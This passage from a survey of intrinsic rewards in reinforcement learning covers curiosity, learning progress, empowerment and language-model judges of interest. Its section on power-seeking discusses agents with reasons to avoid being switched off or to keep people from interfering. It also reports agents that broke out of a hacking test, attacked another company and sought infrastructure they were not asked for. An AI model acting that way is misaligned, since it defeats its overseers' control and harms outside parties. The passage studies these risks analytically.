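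The second test used Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. EDT and EME in the table are bonuses based on how much observations differ from one another. Each figure is an average over five runs.

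| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four of its six rivals explored more without noise. With noise, LPM led disagreement by six points, and the standard deviation across LPM's own runs was 14.6. The experiment is good evidence that LPM resists noise but weak evidence that it explores better than disagreement does.

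The third test was a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. The text of *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that LPM visited the most places in all three versions of the maze, with an average of 1,347.6. But the results caption lists EDT as the best method in the version without noise, with 1,276.1 places, and lists LPM at 1,434.0 with a noisy wall and 1,340.0 with a television that the agent controls. If the average weights the three versions equally, LPM visited about 1,269 places without noise, slightly fewer than EDT. The caption would then be right, and LPM's advantage would come from the two noisy versions.

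On Atari games, LPM came first in four of six comparisons. It began to score on *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

### Choosing which task to practise

Learning progress can also decide which task an agent trains on. The agent still earns its reward for completing the task, but it practises most on tasks where its success rate is changing. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes an early test on five mazes of increasing difficulty in the video game *Minecraft*. An agent that trained only on the hardest maze made no progress, and one that trained on an even mixture improved slowly. A hand-written schedule of two million steps brought the agent to an acceptable level on the hardest maze, and choosing mazes automatically by learning progress did about as well.

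Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, tried this at OpenAI on a much larger set of *Minecraft* tasks. The agent had five minutes to obtain whichever of 107 items the program named, from dirt to diamond tools, and many items required others first. Practising tasks with a middling success rate would be simpler, but the agent may have nothing left to learn from them. For example, jungle planks exist only in jungles, so an agent that starts in a jungle 20% of the time can never succeed more often than that.

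One method keeps two running averages for each task. The fast average follows the measured success rate, and the slow average follows the fast one. The gap between them is the learning progress. For example, an agent that has always failed at a task might suddenly start to succeed 20% of the time and improve no further. If each average moves a tenth of the way towards its target at every update, the gap widens at first, then shrinks towards zero as both averages approach 20%.

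| Updates since the change | Fast average | Slow average | Gap | Reweighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.023 | 0.059 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.176 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The gap grows after the change and closes again once success has levelled off, although the agent still fails four times out of five. It peaks around the tenth update, which is late. Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore pass both averages through the function

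f(p) = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p)

before subtracting. This stretches differences between low success rates, so that a rise from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as one from 60% to 70%. The reweighted gap in the last column peaks around the fifth update. The agent then spends about 90% of its practice on roughly the top fifth of tasks by this measure.

Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as learned if the agent obtained it more than 5% of the time when asked for it. They also gave the agent a bonus for collecting any item on the list, even if the program had asked for a different one.

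| Choice of task | Bonus for collecting items | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 17 |
| Random | For every item | 43 |
| Random | Only for items the agent can't yet reliably obtain | about 70 |
| By learning progress | Only for items the agent can't yet reliably obtain | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from the bonus, and choosing tasks by learning progress added the last 12 items. Kanitscheider and colleagues did not test learning progress without the bonus, so the table doesn't show how well it would do alone. Each figure comes from a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though they report that runs differed little.

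A version that counted only improvements reached 79 items at its best, but the agent kept forgetting how to get many of them. For instance, when the agent got better at collecting saplings, the program sent it to the surface more often. The agent then improved at other surface items, so the program sent it there even more, and it forgot how to mine. The better version uses the absolute value of the gap, so the program also returns to a task when the agent's success rate on it falls. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend the same change to a formula that psychologists use for human curiosity.

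### Predicting progress from the wording of a goal

Measuring progress with running averages takes repeated attempts at every task, so an agent with 25,000 tasks would need more than 25,000 attempts. Designers can instead measure progress for groups of tasks, but they have to know beforehand which tasks belong together. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict progress from the wording of the goal.

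Their agent is itself a small language model with 248 million parameters. A second copy of the same model reads a goal and estimates the chance that the agent will achieve it. The estimator trains on the agent's recent successes and failures, and the program stores its earlier versions. The learning progress on goal g is

|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C_now and C_earlier are the current and an earlier version of the estimator. The agent then picks goals in proportion to this number, apart from a share of random picks that shrinks from 100% to 20% as training goes on. Because the estimator works from language, an attempt to grow one plant also changes its estimates for similar plants that the agent has never tried to grow.

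Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water, and uses plants to raise herbivores and herbivores to raise carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because something essential was missing, and only 0.1% concerned carnivores. After 500,000 attempts, their agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category. Agents that chose goals at random or kept a separate progress record for each goal did not. On goals that the agent had never practised, the new method's estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the separate records, which start every new goal at zero.

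An agent given groups of goals defined by the researchers learned faster still, mainly because one group contained all the impossible goals. Choosing at random among the five groups leads to an impossible goal one time in five, compared with four times in five when choosing among single goals. This mattered most when there was no progress to follow. In one test, the researchers replaced all the goals after the agent had mastered picking things up and growing plants but before it had begun to learn anything harder. Estimated progress was zero everywhere, so every method had to search at random, and the agent with groups found the next learnable goals sooner. When the researchers instead replaced the goals while the agent was learning to raise carnivores, the language-based estimates carried over to the new goals, and the agent using them did about as well as the one with groups. Gaven and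 colleagues advise against extending their results to real-world settings, because they used small models in a controlled game.

### Evidence from people

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tests whether people choose what to study in a similar way. The analysis covers 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player saw a member of one family, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature varied and determined the food. In the second, two features varied but only one mattered, and in the third the food depended on both. In the fourth, the food was random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players chose which family to play on each of 250 further turns. The researchers told 196 of them to learn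 as much as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no goal.

Players who expected a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. Players without a goal preferred the easiest family (33%) and spent 23% of their turns on the random one. Of the 196 players who expected a test, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 without a goal.

Ten and colleagues then fitted a model of choice to each player:

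value of a family = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and LP is the difference in that share between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights w_PC and w_LP describe the player. A model with both terms fitted better than a model with either one alone for more than 70% of players in each group, even after a penalty for the extra term. The researchers conclude from this that people are sensitive to their own progress.

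The average normalised weight on progress was 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with standard deviations of about 0.64. Progress therefore helps to predict individual choices, but many players must have been moving away from families where they were improving. Among players whose choices followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty. The researchers grouped these players by the choices they had made, so the comparison can't show that following progress caused the better results, since people who learn quickly also make more progress to follow.

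Poli, Meyer and colleagues found similar evidence in a later experiment with a different task, reported in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*. People stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more there, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. But *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that psychologists have no agreed way of computing learning progress and that the term could refer to several mechanisms. Evidence for one of these mechanisms doesn't establish the others.

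### Why progress is hard to measure and easy to exploit

An agent can measure its success rate only from a limited number of attempts. If it succeeds half the time and measures the rate from 200 attempts, then measures again from 200 more, chance alone makes the two figures differ by about four percentage points on average. With absolute values, that difference counts as progress, so a task that depends on a coin toss can keep drawing some practice. Leaving a longer gap between the two measurements makes chance matter less, but it also blurs recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues derive the best gap as

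Δt = (8σ² / (nκ²))^¼

where σ² is the variance of a single result, n is the number of attempts in each measurement and κ is how sharply the true success curve bends at that moment. The agent doesn't know κ, because it is trying to find out the shape of that curve.

Even when measured perfectly, learning progress is zero both for a task the agent has mastered and for one it isn't ready to learn. In Little-Zoo, an agent that can grow plants but has never raised an animal shows no progress on either, although only animals are worth practising. Something other than progress has to get the agent to start new tasks, such as the random task choices in Little-Zoo or the bonus for new items in *Minecraft*.

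Like the noise filters, learning progress doesn't measure whether a skill is worth having. A program that can generate endless tasks can assign the agent to fetch two sticks, then three, then three while facing north. Because neural networks transfer skills imperfectly, the agent may fail at each variation at first and get a small reward as it improves. The list of 107 *Minecraft* items avoided this problem because people had chosen it. For open-ended lists, a later method called OMNI uses learning progress to filter out tasks that the agent can't currently improve at, and a language model to judge which of the rest are interesting.

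## Rewards for influence over the environment (empowerment)

Empowerment depends on how much an agent's actions can change what it observes next. It therefore does not run out once the agent knows its surroundings well, as most rewards for novelty, surprise and learning progress do.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure as a single quantity that might lie behind many separate drives. Bacteria seek sugar, chimpanzees seek status and people seek money, and in each case success brings more options. They also mention the board game Othello, where players do better on average if they keep more moves open. Counting moves is too crude in general, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results, so they turned to information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels.

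### Measuring influence in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, which a single yes-or-no answer removes. Four equally likely outcomes take two such answers, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the outcomes have unequal probabilities p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. For an action A and the next state S′, it is

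I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next state for an observer who doesn't know the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. Mutual information is high when the agent's actions can lead to many different next states and each action has a predictable result.

The empowerment of a state s is the highest value that any way of choosing actions could give:

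E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where p(a) is the probability of each action. Because of the maximum, empowerment describes what the agent could do from a state, whatever it actually does there. The table gives one-step values for five cells of a maze with the usual four moves.

| Cell | What the moves do | H(S′) | H(S′ given A) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of an open area | Each leads to a different cell | 2 | 0 | 2 |
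| Corner | Two lead to new cells, two hit a wall | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Dead end | One leads out, three hit a wall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slippery cell | Each works 70% of the time and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Cell with random exits | All lead to one of four cells at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The corner shows why the definition needs a maximum. An agent that picks the four moves equally often stays where it is half the time, which gives only 1.5 bits. If it picks each open move a third of the time and splits the remaining third between the two blocked moves, it gets log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

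The last row shows why the noisy television doesn't attract an agent with this drive. A screen of 200 random pixels carries 200 bits of uncertainty, but knowing the agent's action removes none of them, so the screen adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. A button that brings up a new random picture adds a little, because the agent can tell whether the picture changed. In the central cell, pressing the button would produce a fifth distinguishable outcome and raise empowerment from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.32, however many pictures the television can show.

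Klyubin and colleagues measure the outcome only through the agent's own sensors. An agent that sees only the page gets the same result whether it turns the page with its left hand or its right, but an agent that also feels its hands gets two different results. The designer's choice of sensors therefore affects what counts as influence. They also imagine an animal that lives in total darkness and evolves with empowerment as its fitness measure. If eyes use up resources, the animal would lose them, but if it can produce a flash that it can see, it would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

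### Looking several moves ahead

Empowerment can also cover a sequence of n actions and the state that follows the last one. On a large open floor, the 1,024 possible sequences of five moves end in 36 different cells, so five-step empowerment is log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. Multi-step empowerment can capture influence that single-step empowerment misses. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a lamp with two buttons. The lamp stays dark after the first press and lights up after the second only if the two presses were different. If the agent presses at random and doesn't remember its first press, an observer who knows only one of the presses can't predict whether the lamp will light up any better than chance. The two presses together determine the outcome, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

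The standard exact method for computing empowerment, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, has to go through every sequence of actions and every state. With four possible moves and a horizon of 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences, although on an open grid they end in only 441 different cells. If the states are images, there are too many to list.

### Estimating empowerment with an inverse model

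Mutual information is symmetric, so a designer can also measure it as the reduction in uncertainty about the action once the result is known:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′)

This form only requires guessing which action led from one state to the next, which is what the inverse model in ICM does. Belikov derives a reward from it for each step:

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

Here q is the probability that the inverse model assigns to the agent's action, given the states before and after it, and π is the probability that the policy assigned to that action in advance. In the central cell, an agent that moves at random has π = 1/4 and a trained inverse model has q = 1, so each move earns 2 bits (using base-2 logarithms). In the cell with random exits, the model can do no better than q = 1/4, so the reward is zero. In the corner, an open move earns 2 bits, but bumping into a wall earns only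 1, because the model can't distinguish between the two walls. The average is 1.5 bits, as in the direct calculation.

Training improves the inverse model's predictions and pushes the policy towards varied actions that are easy to identify from their results. The reward here is how well the inverse model identifies the action, whereas in ICM the inverse model only helps to choose features.

On average, the estimate can't be higher than the true mutual information, and it is lower if the inverse model predicts actions poorly. Estimating the same quantity with a forward model is usually harder. From the central cell, the agent can reach four next states, but only one action leads to each, and a simple forward predictor would predict the average of the four.

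Continuous actions cause another difficulty. If a robot arm moves with perfect precision, its final position reveals the chosen movement to any number of decimal places, so the mutual information is infinite. The policy can also raise its reward by making bigger movements. Belikov addresses this by limiting the range of movement and adding noise.

Mohamed and Rezende built an early large-scale version at Google DeepMind. One network inferred a sequence of five actions from the images before and after it, a second proposed sequences to try, and a third learned to output the empowerment of a state directly. Computing time grew linearly with the horizon rather than exponentially. They first checked the estimates in worlds of at most 400 states, small enough for exact calculation. Empowerment was highest in the same places under both methods: the middle of a large room, the centre of a cross-shaped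 one, and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00.

The agents then received no other reward and chose, at each step, the action that led to the highest empowerment. Empowerment was low around a fixed box but high around a box that the agent could push. In a world with a locked door, it was highest near the key until the agent picked up the key, and then highest near the door. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent built a wall across a corridor and survived. In a simulation with a predator, the agent learned to run away, because being caught would move it to a random place whatever it did.

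These results show that one formula can produce behaviour that looks like tool use and self-protection. But the demonstrations took place in small worlds, and Mohamed and Rezende did not compare empowerment with other intrinsic rewards or test whether it helped agents learn a task.

### Learning distinct skills

DIAYN, the method that best matched the fruit flies, rewards an agent in almost the same way, but for a whole style of behaviour, the skill z, instead of a single action:

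r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill, and q(z | s) is the probability a second network gives it after seeing the agent's current state. With eight equally likely skills, the reward is 3 bits if the network identifies the skill with certainty, 2 bits if it gives the right skill a probability of one half, and zero if it gives all eight the same probability. The reward is higher when a skill leads to states that the network won't confuse with those of other skills, so the skills learn to reach different states.

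*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) measured the effect in a simple two-dimensional world. Its score counts how many skills are effectively different, so eight identical skills would score 1 and eight that never overlap would score 8. Untrained skills scored 2.6, and skills trained on mutual information scored 7.6. The score is close to what the training optimised, so the result shows that the method works as designed but not that the skills are useful. Eight skills that end in eight adjacent cells could reach the full 3 bits of mutual information without the agent leaving one corner of the maze.

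For this reason, other methods reward skills that end in places far apart in travel time, or that would take large changes to turn into one another. Lintunen argues that each of these methods commits the designer to one idea of diversity, and his method instead lets the designer specify how skills should differ. When he compared skills by their average direction, the agent learned skills that fanned out around the starting point. When he compared them by how widely they ranged, it learned some that stayed in a small area and others that covered a large one.

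### Settling for a small, controllable spot

Suppose the maze contains a panel of 64 buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. Choosing which button to press gives 6 bits of influence, compared with 2 bits for a move at the best junction. An agent that maximises one-step empowerment will go to the panel and stay there. Unlike the reward from patterned wallpaper, the reward from the panel never fades, because the buttons always light their lamps.

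Belikov compares this to people who get hooked on computer games, which are varied and easy to control. He gives two other cases in which agents can earn reward without achieving anything. An agent with a notebook can write random symbols in it and earn more reward with each one, because the notebook records its choices. Two agents that can exchange messages can each earn the maximum by sending random ones, if the other always answers a given message in the same way.

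Belikov thinks this problem affects all rewards based on information and that a better reward is unlikely to solve it, so he proposes changing the environment instead. If every action uses energy and the agent's movements become unreliable when energy is low, its empowerment falls and it has to leave the panel to recharge. Other agents may also interfere with the panel, though they might instead agree to keep one panel each. Belikov has outlined an experiment with limited resources but has not yet reported results.

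An inverse model is also inaccurate where it has little experience, so the agent underestimates its influence in those places and has little reason to explore them. Mohamed and Rezende point out another limit, which is that their agent responds only to what lies within its horizon. If the horizon is five moves, a key ten moves away adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. An agent driven by empowerment therefore needs another drive, such as novelty, to lead it to new places.

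### Do people seek influence?

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest that evolution may favour bodies and senses that provide more empowerment. This alone would not make any individual want influence. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, looked for such a desire in 29,493 people who played *Little Alchemy 2* online. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make up to 720 others. They receive no money or points.

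The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make. "Human" can help make 83 and "alien" one. This measure is simpler than mutual information, but it is based on the same idea of counting options. Players don't know in advance what will work, so the researchers trained neural networks on part of the game to predict the rest, as a stand-in for players' general knowledge. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead.

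Empowerment predicted players' choices better than a preference for rarely used elements did, with a regression coefficient of 0.38 against 0.22. Players also tended to keep playing after making an empowering element. Some of this could come from a simpler wish to make combinations that work, since a failed combination gives no empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared only combinations with the same outcome, success or failure, empowerment still had an effect, but its coefficient was 0.08 in a version based on the game's actual rules. So there is evidence that players look beyond the next success, but it is much weaker than the 0.38 coefficient suggests.

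A second experiment used a similar game, in which 97 people saw meaningful elements and 98 saw scrambled pictures with nonsense names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first group and −0.05 in the second. People can apparently seek influence only when they already have some idea what things can do. Both groups earned money for new elements, so this experiment doesn't isolate intrinsic motivation.

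Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared people with learning agents in *Crafter*, a simplified game similar to *Minecraft*. The 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes with no set objective. Adults got further than agents trained for a million steps with rewards for reaching varied states or gaining information, while children did about as well as the information-seeking agents on most measures. Among both adults and children, those who achieved more also had higher total empowerment.

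That correlation is weak evidence that players are driven to seek influence. Lidayan and colleagues add up empowerment over all the situations a player has experienced, so players who reach more situations tend to have higher totals whatever motivates them. They trained no agents on empowerment because it took too much computation at that scale. A direct comparison between people and agents that seek influence is still missing.

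### Influence as a drive and power-seeking

Researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI have long argued that a capable agent has reason to keep running and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned part of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average return an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions.

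Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or go through a door and choose among three others. If each final state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of the four is behind the door three times out of four. The best state behind the door has an average reward of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for being switched off. Turner and colleagues prove that, in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

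Empowerment ranks the two choices in the same order, with log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits behind the door and 0 bits once the robot is off. But an agent with an ordinary goal seeks power only as far as power helps with the goal, while an agent rewarded for empowerment seeks influence for its own sake. A designer who wants to be able to switch such an agent off is working against its reward. Belikov notes that other agents lower an agent's empowerment when they behave unpredictably, but may leave it high when they are predictable or submissive. An agent with this drive would therefore have a reason to keep people from interfering.

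So far, the drive's weaknesses have limited this risk. An agent that looks five moves ahead has no reason to plan for distant power, and an agent that learns to work a panel of buttons isn't seeking wider control. These limits exist largely because influence is hard to estimate, a problem researchers are trying to solve. The theorems also have limits. They describe optimal agents, while training produces imperfect ones, and they count reward functions as if every arrangement of rewards were equally relevant, while designers choose particular rewards. Whether training on a reward for influence would produce an agent that wants influence is a separate question.

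Agents can seek general capabilities without being explicitly rewarded for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked the company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, later said that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that it might be generally useful to the group. Their task prompts had not asked for this. This is one incident, and the account of the agents' motives relies partly on their written reasoning. Still, their behaviour is closer to what Turner and colleagues describe than anything in a grid world.

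### Rewarding the influence of people

Empowerment can also measure someone else's influence. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) rewarded an assistant for the empowerment of the person it was helping. Most assistants try to infer what the person wants, and do harm if they guess wrong. Suppose an assistant in the maze unlocks a door, which raises the number of cells the person can reach in five moves from 36 to 50. The person's empowerment rises by about 0.47 bits, whichever cell they want to reach.

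In simulations, Du and colleagues found that this approach avoided failures that goal inference has when the goal is ambiguous or the assistant has the wrong list of possible goals. Computing empowerment was too slow for live use, so they replaced it with a simpler measure of how varied the person's reachable states were. In tests with this measure, the assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues used learned representations to estimate the person's influence in larger worlds, including *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook together.

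*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code. The method trains the model to write the parts that are predictable from what the programmer has already written, and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. It needs only existing text, not ratings from people. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. The study supports the claim that programmers like an assistant that stops sooner, but it was too small and short to show whether they kept more control over their projects.

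The measure has the same weaknesses when it is used to reward an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment. A panel of 64 useless buttons would raise a person's empowerment as easily as an agent's, and the reward is the same whether the person wants to do good or harm. The reward also gives the assistant mixed incentives about being shut down. A working off switch gives the person one more option, so the assistant has a reason to leave it alone. But if the person's options depend on the assistant's help, pressing the switch would reduce them, and the assistant would have a reason to discourage the person from pressing it.

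Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, put assistants in grid worlds with more than one person. An assistant rewarded for one person's empowerment could sharply reduce another person's influence and reward. Rewarding the assistant for everyone's empowerment together lessened the harm, but the person it was meant to help then earned less reward.

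## Language models as judges of what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to identify the trivial tasks that selection by learning progress does not exclude. A language model learns to predict text by training on a vast sample of human writing. In OMNI it serves as the model of interestingness, labelling each task in a list as interesting or boring.

### The case against formulas

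Zhang and colleagues object to formulas for interest because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial results that differ on the surface. Zhang and colleagues expect any hand-written definition to fail in a similar way, because people recognise an interesting problem more easily than they can say what makes it interesting.

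However, people often write about what interests or bores them. A language model trained on this writing should have learned what people find interesting, so a designer can ask it whether a task is interesting instead of writing a definition. Zhang and colleagues use "interesting" to mean roughly that a task is worth learning and different enough from what the agent can already do.

Language models are still subject to Goodhart's law, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If a designer trained a program to invent tasks that the judge likes, the judge's approval would probably become a poor measure of whether a task is interesting. OMNI mostly avoids this problem because it rewards the agent for completing a task, not for the judge's verdict on it, so the agent gains nothing by fooling the judge. Methods such as Motif are more exposed because they turn a language model's preferences into the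 reward itself.

### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI starts from the measure of learning progress that Kanitscheider and colleagues used in *Minecraft*, after correcting each success rate for what an agent acting at random would achieve. It then divides the tasks into two lists:

1. The program sorts all the tasks by the agent's success rate.
2. It takes the task with the highest success rate that is not yet on either list and puts it on the interesting list.
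3. It gives the language model the interesting list, described as things the agent does well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are interesting. Tasks that the model calls boring go on the boring list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every task is on a list.
5. It multiplies the learning-progress weight of each boring task by 0.001, leaves the other weights unchanged, and draws the agent's next tasks in proportion to the results.

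Suppose the agent does best at collecting wood. That task goes on the interesting list, and the language model classifies collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring. The next task on the interesting list might then be placing a table instead of collecting two pieces of wood.

If an agent is improving equally fast at 50 tasks and the judge calls 45 of them boring, learning progress alone would give the five interesting tasks 10% of the practice. The factor of 0.001 raises their share to 5 / (5 + 45 × 0.001), or about 99%.

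### The tests in Crafter and BabyAI

The main test used *Crafter*, with its survival element removed. Zhang and colleagues kept 15 of the game's tasks, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe, and called these interesting. They mixed these with 90 boring tasks and 1,023 extremely hard ones that the agent always failed by definition. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting.

They also tested the method, with GPT-4 as the judge, in BabyAI, a grid of four small rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Each of its 1,364 tasks is a chain of up to five instructions, such as going to one object and then opening a door.

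The table shows the median of ten runs of 100 million steps. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at it at least 20% of the time.

| Choice of task | *Crafter*: tasks learned (of 105 that were possible) | *Crafter*: interesting tasks learned (of 15) | *Crafter*: average success on interesting tasks | BabyAI: tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3 | 10% | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% | 4 |
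| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 | 78% | 8 |

In *Crafter*, the language model's filter also helped with the boring tasks, although the agent practised them less, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting one piece of wood has little more to learn to collect three. The gain in BabyAI was small in absolute terms, since average success over all the tasks stayed below 1% with every method.

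Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with hand-written labels, which marked the 15 *Crafter* tasks as interesting and everything else as boring. The agent did about equally well with either, so GPT-3 had in effect reproduced the researchers' labels.

### How the researchers defined boring

Those labels favoured the method. The 90 boring tasks were all numerical repeats of the 15 interesting ones, such as "collect 2 wood" or "make 5 stone sword". The prompt for GPT-3 contained three worked examples that each marked repeats of a mastered task as boring. For instance, collecting two or three pieces of wood counted as boring for an agent that could already collect wood. GPT-3 therefore had to apply a pattern it had just seen, so the test provides little evidence about whether it shares people's sense of what is worth learning.

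A simpler method performed about as well as GPT-3 on these tasks, with no significant difference between the two. Zhang and colleagues used a standard program to convert each task description into a list of numbers, grouped descriptions with similar numbers, and called a task boring if it fell into the same group as one already on the interesting list.

The language model did better when the boring tasks also included 105 combinations of two interesting tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The simpler method tended to classify a combination as new because its description was longer. The agent learned 96 tasks with GPT-3 as judge, 67 with learning progress alone and 101 with the answer key. This is better evidence for OMNI than the main test, because GPT-3 had to infer that doing two familiar things in a row teaches an agent little.

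In another variation, Zhang and colleagues added synonyms for existing tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and GPT-3 wrongly judged them boring. The agent had no knowledge of English, so it had to learn each phrase separately. With GPT-3's judgments it learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned from learning progress alone. When the researchers added a note to the prompt that the agent sees synonyms as completely different tasks, GPT-3's judgments changed and the agent learned 393.

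In an experiment in a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed new tasks during training and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. For an agent that could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick anything up, it suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when the program added random tasks and chose among them by learning progress. But many of the random tasks were long sequences, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 proposes tasks of manageable difficulty, but not that it proposes interesting ones.

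### Writing the environment as well

OMNI can only propose tasks that its environment allows. In *OMNI-EPIC* (EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code"), Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had the language model write the environment too. They ultimately aim to build a system that could generate any possible learning environment, but this version writes code for a single physics simulator.

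The system keeps an archive of every task that the agents have learned or failed. It picks an archived task at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and asks a language model for a task that is new, interesting and learnable. A language model then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and has up to five tries to fix it. A judge then compares the finished task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. This check is useful because the task generator is given only a small part of the archive.

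A simulated robot then trains on the task, starting from the policy learned on the most similar solved task. Code that the language model wrote separately from the reward checks whether the robot has succeeded. If the robot fails, the model revises the task, for example by removing obstacles, and after a set number of failures the task goes into the archive as failed.

In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too. After a robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing. The run produced 16 solved tasks and 6 failed ones, and the judge discarded 1. Fifty people who looked at the robots' attempts agreed with the program's verdict on success 72.7% of the time, so some tasks listed as solved in the archive may not look solved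 to a person.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version without an archive and a version that was never asked for interesting tasks. The full system produced a wider variety of tasks, measured by how much of a map of task descriptions and code they covered. It also scored higher on a count of tasks that were learnable, solved and interesting. But a language model decided which tasks were interesting for that count, so the same kind of judge that had shaped the system also partly scored it. The variety measure is more independent, though it doesn't measure whether the tasks are worth learning. They trained a separate agent for each task and did not test whether any agent became more generally capable.

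The premise has since spread to systems that do research. Jeff Clune, a co-author of both OMNI papers, helped build The AI Scientist, which uses a language model to judge its own research ideas. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) list it and Kosmos, another automated discovery system, among those that use language models in place of human judgements of interest. They call the results impressive, but point out that nobody had validated the assumption by directly comparing the goals that models and people choose.

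### Ratings of mathematics problems

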